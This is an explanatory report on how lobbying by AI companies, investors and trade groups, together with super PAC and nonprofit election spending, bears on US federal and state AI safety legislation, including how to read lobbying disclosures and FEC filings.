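# How industry lobbying and campaign money shape AI safety legislation and the witnesses who testify on it

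## How companies and funders can reach an AI bill

AI safety legislation means bills that impose duties such as risk plans, audits or incident reports on developers of the most capable AI models. Lawmakers usually define these companies, called frontier developers, by their revenue and the computing power used to train their models. Congress has passed no comprehensive law of this kind, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own, and other states are debating bills. Companies, investors, trade groups and philanthropic funders spend money to influence both federal and state legislation. They hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising, fund research, send witnesses to hearings and recruit people from government.

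Much of what companies and funders do to influence an AI bill is ordinary politics. Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry participation is an important part of policymaking but can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers the rules toward its own interest and away from the public's. To tell ordinary participation from capture, an investigator has to know who has an interest in the bill, how it moves through the legislature, and which law governs each kind of payment.

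### The actors and what they want

The frontier developers include Google, Meta, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Their lobbyists in Washington work mainly on rules for releasing new models, on data centres, and on whether developers make public a model's parameters (the numbers needed to run a copy), according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

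These companies often disagree on safety bills, so any claim about what "the AI industry" wanted from a bill needs to name the companies. In spring 2026, Illinois senators considered two proposals. Senate Bill 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for massive harms, such as at least $1 billion in property damage, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety plans. Senate Bill 3261 would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents to the state attorney general. OpenAI supported the liability shield. Anthropic opposed it and testified for the audit bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Yet both companies endorsed the audit legislation that passed in May and that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party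 safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Massachusetts then took up a proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, and the companies were divided again, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has a large stake in export rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

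Investors have stakes in many AI companies at once. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has put billions of dollars into the sector, are among the main funders of Leading the Future, an election-spending network. It backs candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, also wants one national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued for it at a December panel covered in Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

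Safety-minded donors have their own network, Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its funders include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Philanthropies with similar aims can do less. Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains that a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do no campaign work and only limited lobbying. Research grants are therefore an obvious tool for these philanthropies. Civil-society groups agree with these donors on some points, but many come to AI from privacy, consumer protection or campaign finance. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), on the same panel as Schruers, argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

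### Drafting

Suppose a member of the US House wants a bill covering any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer would have to publish a risk plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents. The bill has no number or public text yet, and a few staff members are choosing the definitions. This is probably the easiest time for a company to get a higher threshold or a vaguer audit clause.

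Some companies propose their own bill text. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported in October that a leaked Anthropic bill had put the company on the defensive.

Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence a law, rule or policy, though each lobbying register has its own legal definition. The federal definition comes from the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (available on GovInfo). Under the Act, a "lobbying contact" is an oral or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about the formulation, modification or adoption of federal legislation, among other subjects. This includes legislative proposals, so the definition covers contacts made while a bill is being drafted. Covered officials include members of Congress, their employees and committee staff. "Lobbying activities" is a broader term that also covers planning and background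 research, if the research is intended, when it is done, for use in a contact.

A "lobbyist" is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and spends at least 20 percent of their work for that client over three months on lobbying activities. An executive who calls senators one afternoon a month could influence a bill without qualifying as a lobbyist.

Two exceptions to the definition of a lobbying contact matter a good deal for technical legislation: written answers to an official's request for specific information, and articles or reports that their authors distribute to the public. If a House staff member emails a developer to ask how engineers would define a "serious incident", the written reply can end up in the bill without counting as a lobbying contact. Political scientists call such help an information subsidy, meaning research, drafting or expertise that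 an interested party supplies free to lawmakers. The help may be accurate and badly needed but still reflect the supplier's assumptions. CCIA's chief economist, for instance, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

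The same staff members can also receive job offers. A job offer is not in itself a communication about legislation, so it too falls outside the lobbying definition. Movement between public office and the companies or groups that the office affects is usually called the revolving door, and it happens on every side of this dispute. For example, two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, lead Public First. The hope of a later job might lead a drafter to write a weaker bill without anyone asking for one. But employers also hire former officials because few other people know the subject.

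### The committee hearing

Once the sponsor introduces the bill, a committee may call witnesses. A company may pay the same person to lobby and to testify, but the 1995 Act does not count testimony before a congressional committee, or material submitted for the public record of the hearing, as a lobbying contact. A developer's policy director makes a lobbying contact if she tells a committee aide in private that yearly audits are unworkable, but not if she says so while testifying. Her testimony instead appears in the hearing record, and in the House, the Truth in Testimony rule requires non-government witnesses to disclose certain funding and interests.

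Companies can lobby around a hearing as well as testify at it. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia sought Democratic lobbyists and outside counsel ahead of Huang's scheduled appearances before House and Senate panels in December 2026. A call from one of those lobbyists to a senator's office about an export bill would count as a lobbying contact, but Huang's testimony would not.

Witnesses can also affect a bill without asking for any particular change, by shaping members' initial understanding of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for this influence in six Senate hearings on AI oversight, coding the transcripts for ideas about technological progress and the public interest that favour industry. This influence is harder to demonstrate than a successful request for an amendment because there is no altered clause to cite as evidence.

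### Amendment

In committee, members vote on changes to the text. Lobbyists return with specific wording, and changing a few words can decide what the bill does. The clearest current example concerns preemption, where a federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act, a real House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, uses the same computing threshold as the imaginary bill. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, Trahan released an outline that would change the clause to floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws stand.

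Suppose Massachusetts required an evaluation every four months, while the imaginary bill required only a yearly audit. A clause like the original one could override the state's requirement, whereas a floor would preserve it. Even with a floor, somebody would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and that decision could be contested. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this problem.

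Text also moves between bills, and bills can be amended after they leave committee, so an investigator who searches only by bill number will miss some changes. Lawmakers have been trying to attach chip export restrictions to the yearly defence bill, and a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an energy and data-centre bill that still faced amendment before final passage after the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it.

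### The floor vote and the election behind it

When the bill reaches the floor, lobbyists can still talk to members, but members also have to think about an election. Campaign money comes in two legal forms that news reports often fail to distinguish.

A campaign contribution is money that a donor gives directly to a candidate, party or political committee. The law caps contributions to candidates. For federal elections in 2025 and 2026, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*. An independent expenditure is money spent, without coordinating with a candidate or party, on a message that expressly urges voters to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate. The law does not cap independent expenditures.

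Coordination with a campaign separates a contribution from an independent expenditure. FEC's *Making independent expenditures* sets out a three-part test: who paid, what the message contains, and how the payer and the campaign interacted. A message that meets all three parts counts against the contribution limits. Under a safe harbour in the test, a candidate may answer a question about her position on legislation without triggering the rule, provided that she does not discuss campaign plans or needs. An AI-funded group may therefore ask a candidate where she stands on audits and then spend millions for or against her.

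Such spending usually goes through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise unlimited sums, including from corporations, but must name its donors and cannot contribute to candidates. The same network often includes a social-welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) group, with a similar name, which usually need not publish its donors. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets such a group make lobbying its primary activity, but not election work. Where that line falls is disputed, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes claims that some of these groups should register as political committees and accept the limits and disclosure that follow.

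Public First shows why the distinction matters. In February, the Los Angeles Times called it a super PAC and reported that Anthropic had pledged it $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's millions went to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, and lists Amodei's personal $1 million separately. Money can also pass between the two kinds of group. Defend our Values, a super PAC in the network, reported receiving $50,000 from Public First's advocacy arm, and its filing names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's funders.

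Election ads seldom mention the bill. When Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI law, ran for Congress, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent heavily against him. Its ads attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that contracts with immigration enforcement. Such spending may affect legislation more by influencing other lawmakers than by defeating any one candidate. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, told the Los Angeles Times that lawmakers in both parties feared a repeat of the cryptocurrency industry's campaign spending in 2024.

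### Signature or veto

If both chambers pass the imaginary bill, the president signs or vetoes it. The president is a covered official under the 1995 Act, so a paid request for a veto can be a lobbying contact. Governors are not covered officials, so anyone investigating a state bill has to use that state's register and definitions. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

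Companies can still challenge an AI bill after it is signed into law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

### Four questions to keep apart

At each of these stages, an investigator can ask who paid, what they asked for, what changed, and whether the payment caused the change. Each question needs separate evidence.

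The answer to "who paid" should name the person or legal entity that gave the money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to Leading the Future, but that was not a gift from OpenAI, and Amodei's donation was likewise not a gift from Anthropic. It may still be reasonable to infer that an executive and a company share an interest, but the inference should be labeled as one. Letters, testimony, draft text and public endorsements are the best evidence of what a payer asked for, since a reader could learn nothing about audits from the Bores advertisements. Comparing versions of the bill shows what changed. These first three questions have clear answers in Connecticut, where a named trade association made a specific request and the governor did the opposite.

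It is much harder to show that the money changed election results. Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but many were running in safe seats and would presumably have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed losers. Bores lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

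The same caution applies when the result pleases safety advocates. Trahan's floor preemption outline came out about two weeks after an election in which Public First had spent heavily on candidates who favour stricter rules, but Trahan might well have made the change without that money. The election also gave Democrats both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Better evidence of the money's effect would be drafts from before and after a particular meeting, a staff member's account of why a clause changed, or the behaviour of similar lawmakers who received no support.

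## Reading lobbying disclosures

To find out who paid to influence a federal AI bill, an investigator can start with the public reports that companies and lobbying firms file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. These reports are good evidence of who hired whom, but they reveal much less about what a company wanted. Their totals are also easy to add up incorrectly.

### Who has to register

Lobbying firms and companies that employ their own lobbyists are responsible for registering. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the thresholds that apply once someone meets the Act's definition of a lobbyist. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and a company with in-house lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Inside Political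 Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) gives the earlier figures as $3,000 and $14,000. The thresholds change with inflation every four years, so the 2025 figures still apply in 2026.

The firm or company has 45 days to register after it hires someone to make more than one lobbying contact or after an employee makes a second contact, whichever comes first.

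To count as a lobbyist, one person has to meet both the contact test and the 20 percent test. In the Guidance's example, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for that client on lobbying activities. The other spends 25 percent of his time on lobbying activities but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays. A developer's law firm could divide its work on an AI bill the same way and never appear in the register.

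The Clerk and the Secretary review filings but have no power to enforce the Act. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcing it.

### What the reports contain

Registrants file a report called an LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. An outside firm files one for each client and reports its income from that client. A company with in-house lobbyists files a single report and gives its total lobbying expenses. Both figures are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The report also lists the general issue areas, the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. When a lobbyist first appears for a client, the report must list any covered government jobs the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years.

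Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million in lobbying expenses across five issue areas for the first quarter of 2026. Under trade, it listed the yearly defence bill and three bills on chip exports and remote access to chips: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. It named five lobbyists, four of whom had held government posts. Under the other four headings, it listed broad subjects such as quantum computing and competition policy, and noted that no specific legislation was pending.

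A company's total must include the salaries of the lobbyists it names, fees to outside lobbying firms, the part of any trade association dues that pays for lobbying, and the time other employees spend on lobbying. If Nvidia's chief executive flew to Washington to lobby a senator, part of his salary and the cost of the trip would count towards Nvidia's total, even though he would not be listed as a lobbyist.

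Each registrant and each listed lobbyist also files a second report, the LD-203, twice a year. It lists contributions of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and leadership PACs, which lawmakers use to support their colleagues. It also lists payments for events honouring officials. An investigator can use it to check whether a developer's lobbyist gave money to members of the congressional committee handling a bill. Filers do not have to list contributions to state candidates or super PACs.

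### Searching by bill number

The federal database has no separate field for bill numbers, so registrants type them into a description of the issues, in varying formats. Nvidia's report has "H.R.3447" without a space and "H.R. 6875" with one. A careful search covers both forms, the bill's short title, its companion in the other chamber, and any larger bill that absorbed its text. Lobbying from the drafting period, before a bill has a number, can be found only by searching for subject words such as "preemption" or "frontier models".

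The Guidance tells registrants that a bill number alone is not enough, because a long bill can contain many unrelated provisions. A good entry also names the provision. An investigator who finds only a number knows that the company lobbied on the bill, but not whether it cared about the audit clause or another provision.

Searching for the company as a client, and not only as a registrant, also helps because it brings up the reports of its outside firms. Sources disagree about when Anthropic started lobbying, for example, most likely because an outside firm registered first and Anthropic registered its own staff later. Axios (2023) found that Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, dates Anthropic's first lobbying to March 2024.

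In California, companies that employ lobbyists to work on state bills file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State. The reports list the bills and show payments to outside firms separately from in-house costs, which helps readers avoid counting the same money twice. In New York, lobbyists report every two months, and state law also covers lobbying of many local governments.

### The current totals

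In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, reported that each figure was a company record. The table below adds the two earlier quarters. Nvidia's first-quarter figure comes from its own filing. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) provides the first-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) provides the second-quarter figures.

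| Reported federal lobbying in 2026 ($ million) | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Sum | 3.87 | 4.42 | 5.79 |

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta reported about $13.1 million for the same six months, more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and Alphabet reported about $9.4 million. But Meta and Alphabet also lobby on child safety, copyright and many other issues, so their totals don't show how much they spent on AI safety legislation.

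A company's lobbying total depends on which legal entities it includes. For the second quarter, Axios reported $3.57 million in spending by Google, while Issue One reported $5.3 million by Alphabet. Alphabet files through its subsidiaries, as Munis notes, so the lower figure probably leaves some of them out.

Issue One also found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, up from 307 in the first. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. Issue One counted people rather than working time, so someone who spends a small part of the week lobbying for Meta counts the same as someone who does it full time.

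Issue One's spending total of $41.8 million covers 11 companies and their leading trade associations from January to June. The article's subheading gives the period as April through June, but the daily average of $230,000 matches the total only over the full six months.

The largest figure in circulation comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which found that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Its reporters searched the firms' reports for keywords, including "robotics", "big data" and "autonomous vehicles" as well as "AI", and added up the income from the matching reports. Firms do not have to divide their income by issue, so the total may include the whole fee from a report that mentions AI alongside taxes and tariffs. The count excludes companies' own reports, and therefore the cost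 of their in-house lobbyists. Adding the companies' totals to it would probably count some money twice, because those totals should already include payments to outside firms.

### Two totals for the same quarter

That last rule helps explain a discrepancy in the third-quarter figures. The three companies' reports add up to $5.79 million, but Infobae reported that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, which is about $1.71 million more.

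Infobae attributes it to accounting methods. The US Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), on which OpenAI reported $890,000 in lobbying expenses for the last quarter of 2025, offers three methods. Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions. Method B is for charities that report their lobbying under the tax code. Method C uses the tax code's rules for businesses and trade associations. Anthropic and OpenAI use Method A, and Nvidia uses Method C.

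The choice of reporting method affects comparisons between companies. Under Method C, Nvidia has to include money spent on lobbying state and local officials and on campaigns urging the public to contact lawmakers, both of which Method A leaves out. But Method C uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which covers fewer executive branch officials. Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic in the third quarter is therefore very weak evidence that it spent more on the same activities.

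But the choice of method cannot explain the two totals. Nvidia had already used Method C to calculate its $2.15 million, and adding that figure to the other two gives $5.79 million regardless of the definitions behind it. The $7.5 million total must include money from outside the three companies' reports.

The most likely explanation is the income that outside firms reported. Infobae's other figures for Nvidia are consistent with this. It put the company's spending for 2026 so far at $6.04 million, but the three quarterly reports add up to $4.69 million, a difference of $1.35 million, or about $450,000 a quarter. Infobae also reported that Nvidia's spending rose by 53.5 percent between the second and third quarters, while the company's own figures show a rise of 72 percent. Adding $450,000 to each of those quarters gives $1.70 million and $2.60 million, a rise of about 53 percent. We would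 expect a steady extra sum like this if Nvidia kept several firms on retainer, and Bloomberg Government names the Vogel Group and BGR Group among the firms that work for it.

The figures for Nvidia's 2025 spending show the same pattern. Infobae puts the total at $6 million, while NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, says the company disclosed almost $5 million. Bloomberg Government, which counts only payments to outside firms, compared Nvidia's spending that year with that of a music trade group, which had paid a little over $1 million. Adding a similar amount to the $5 million would produce Infobae's figure.

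Nvidia's extra $450,000 would account for only about a quarter of the $1.71 million gap. Most of the rest would have to come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not use tax-code accounting. The gap was also about the same size in the second quarter. POGO found that combined spending had risen by 23 percent since then, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, compared with $4.42 million in the companies' reports.

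So the larger total very probably counts outside firms' fees twice, and $5.79 million is the better figure. To confirm this, an investigator would need to check whether the income in every outside firm's third-quarter reports for the three clients adds up to roughly $1.71 million. Some fees for lobbying executive branch officials may fall outside the tax code's definition of lobbying, so adding them to Nvidia's total would not always be double counting. Under Method A, there is no such reason to add fees to Anthropic's or OpenAI's totals.

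### What the reports leave out

Even a correct total does not show which side a company took. Nvidia listed the AI OVERWATCH Act in its first-quarter report, and Anthropic listed the bill's export controls in its third-quarter report. Their entries would look much the same, although Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China and Anthropic has publicly called for tighter controls on chip exports. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the general point that a listed subject does not reveal support or opposition, so readers need public statements and other documents to find a company's position.

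The reports do not show how much a company spent on each bill. Nvidia gave one figure, $1.29 million, for all five of its issue areas. Lobbying on export bills may have accounted for most of that or only a small part, so dividing the total by the number of bills would not show what Nvidia spent on each.

Advertising is another large gap in the disclosures. Under Method A, a company that plans a campaign urging voters to call their representatives must count the cost of producing the plan, but not the fees for placing the ads. A group that buys ads but never contacts officials does not have to register. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption by Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. The campaign's budget exceeded the combined lobbying expenses of Nvidia, Anthropic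 and OpenAI in any quarter of 2026.

Some paid advisers do not appear in the register because they do not lobby for the client. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, gets advice on its AI messaging from the firm Forbes Tate Partners. Forbes Tate ranked among the top 20 firms by AI lobbying income in 2025, but Bloomberg Government found that it was not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees from TurbineOne are not public. The arrangement is legal, and the advice may have nothing to do with any bill, but an outsider cannot tell from the register whether it does.

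Coalitions can hide their funders more completely. When a coalition hires lobbyists, the Act treats the coalition, not its members, as the client. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition spent a record $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, but that total does not show which members paid for it. The filings must name a member only if it contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. In the Guidance's example, an association does not have to name an organisation that pays it $30,000 a month towards lobbying, attends its annual meeting and passes on a list of priorities. A coalition can usually leave even an active member out of the filing if it lists the member on a public website and gives the page's address in the filing.

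A coalition may also deal with government without registering to lobby. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy. Axios noted at the time that the Forum did not plan to lobby.

Other public records can provide some of the missing information. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* used company filings to identify the legal president of the nonprofit Build American AI, who was formerly a managing director at the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. A co-founder of that firm helps run Leading the Future. These links show who organised the campaign, but not who paid for it.

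In January 2026, OpenAI filed a statement with the state of California in which the full name of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2026). The statement is in the state's campaign finance records, so a search of lobbying reports alone would miss it.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

The simplest reform would make lobbyists state their position on each bill. Colorado already asks lobbyists whether they support, oppose or are monitoring a bill, or want to amend it. A single label could mislead, because a company may like a bill's audit clause and dislike its penalties. That is a reason to ask about specific provisions, which the federal Guidance already expects registrants to name.

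Requiring lobbyists to report a sum for each bill would be harder, because a lobbyist may raise four bills in one meeting, and dividing the cost between them would be partly guesswork. Reporting broad spending ranges might be more honest than reporting exact amounts.

In 2011, an American Bar Association task force recommended abolishing the 20 percent test and requiring firms that provide strategy, polling or public relations for a lobbying campaign to disclose their work. This would reveal some of the advisers who now go undisclosed. The extra paperwork would be hardest on small organisations and on experts who speak to Congress only occasionally. A developer with a large legal department could handle it much more easily than a university laboratory. Exempting small sums would solve much of this problem.

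The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* describes a 2007 law that made lobbying reports more frequent and more detailed. During debate on the law, senators removed a clause that would have required reports from firms paid to run advertising campaigns meant to stir up public pressure. Opponents argued that the clause would burden citizens who were organising to petition their government.

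Requiring coalitions to name their funders may burden freedom of association, because people may avoid an unpopular cause if joining it makes their names public. The National Association of Manufacturers made this argument against a 2007 law that requires lobbying coalitions to name their active members, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2009. Congress could probably extend the requirement to large corporate funders that take no active part. The constitutional objection would be stronger if the rule also covered individual donors.

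In a proposal published by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), shareholders criticise Nvidia for not disclosing how much of its money trade associations and social-welfare groups use for lobbying, and they also ask about state lobbying. Under Method C, Nvidia's federal totals should already include that spending, but nobody outside the company can separate it from the rest. The shareholders point out that Exxon and Procter & Gamble already report their state lobbying and their indirect lobbying through other groups. A company might reply that such reporting would reveal its strategy to competitors that disclose nothing, which is a reason to prefer a legal requirement that applies to all of them.

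## Following election spending

Election spending is easier to follow than lobbying, because a super PAC must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who gave it money and which candidates it spent the money on. But the committee that buys an advertisement is often not the one that collected the donations, so tracing the money usually takes more than one report. In the AI super PAC networks, the money sometimes comes from a nonprofit that does not publish its donors.

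### From an advertisement back to its donors

In early 2026, the super PAC Think Big sent mailings urging voters in New York's 12th congressional district to reject Alex Bores. Think Big serves as the Democratic arm of another super PAC, Leading the Future. Scripps News checked Think Big's FEC records and found that most of its money came from Leading the Future. The next step is to find out who funded Leading the Future.

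Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers August 15 to December 31, 2025. Schedule A, the list of receipts, includes $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Schedule B, the list of payments, shows that on December 15 the committee sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, the committee's Republican arm.

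Leading the Future reported no independent expenditures of its own for 2025 and still had none in early June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Someone who searched only under the network's best-known name would wrongly conclude that the network had bought no election ads.

Adding up every line of Schedule A would also count $25 million twice. The schedule lists the firm's $25 million and lists it again as $12.5 million from each of its two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The total would come to $75.1 million, when the committee had received $50.1 million. The form includes a field for each donor's employer, so Brockman's entry names OpenAI even though the company didn't give the money.

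These records show who gave to Leading the Future, but not whose money paid for a given mailing, because the committee pools its donations before passing the money on. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. By the end of March, they had supplied about two-thirds of the committee's donations and the Brockmans about one-third.

Donors can also be hard to identify during an election. Committees must report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but they report donations less often. Building the Future, a super PAC that joined the network late, began running ads in mid-October. On December 1, Transformer's tracker showed that the committee had spent $2.51 million, all of it for the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham in South Carolina. The latest figures for its receipts ran only through September 30 and showed no money received. The network's usual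 donors probably paid for the ads, but those figures could not confirm it.

### Where the trail ends

In October 2025, Leading the Future gave $500,000 to Build American AI, its affiliated social-welfare nonprofit. That would pay for only 5% of the nonprofit's $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption. Most of the rest presumably came from donors the nonprofit does not have to name.

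In the Public First network, a nonprofit passes money to super PACs. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) links the nonprofit, Public First Action, to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for candidates of either party.

By spring 2026, the nonprofit Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to these super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The donors behind that sum are unknown. Six people had given to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include two Anthropic employees, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that this use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard",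 but Transformer found no other AI nonprofit funding super PACs at the time.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page tracking the network's spending, argues that the network's layers of committees and its nonprofit obscure where the money came from. This is a fair description of Build American AI, but for election ads the layers mostly add a step to tracing the money. At least in spring 2026, Leading the Future's election money was easier to trace than Public First's, even though Public First campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent.

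### Anthropic's share

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, and barred the use of either gift for elections (Anthropic, 2026). Many news outlets had assumed that the first gift would pay for campaign ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction on the first gift only after Transformer asked whether it complied with the ban on political contributions from government contractors. By contrast, Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

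The restricted money can still matter politically. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under tax rules. The limit on election work by social-welfare nonprofits is usually interpreted as less than half of a group's spending. Under that interpretation, if Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on candidates.

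Public First Action announced on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million. Axios reported that Anthropic had given $20 million by then, or at most a quarter of the total. Anthropic's second gift would have brought the total above $100 million, making its share at most 40 percent. Scripps News reported that half of the nonprofit's $80 million came from Anthropic, but this combines figures from different dates.

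When Anthropic announced its first donation, it wrote that effective AI governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of self-interest, but a company can gain from a rule that also binds it, and no one can determine its motive from donation records.

### The gift that Brockman withdrew

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, but the second donation never arrived. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for them. Some employees had criticised his gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI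 had stated ten days before his message that no outside political group spoke for it. The message did not become public until September 30.

The withdrawal shows why an investigator should not count a pledge as a donation. In January, Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. The lead committee's filing showed $50.3 million, including interest. The affiliates may have held part of the difference, but the $125 million may also have included pledges such as Brockman's.

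### Guardrails Alliance and Meta

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. Some of OpenAI's own staff announced in July that they planned to give it over $200,000 between them. The PAC spent more than $1 million each against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican House candidate in Montana, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Both candidates lost. The PAC also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated Gomez.

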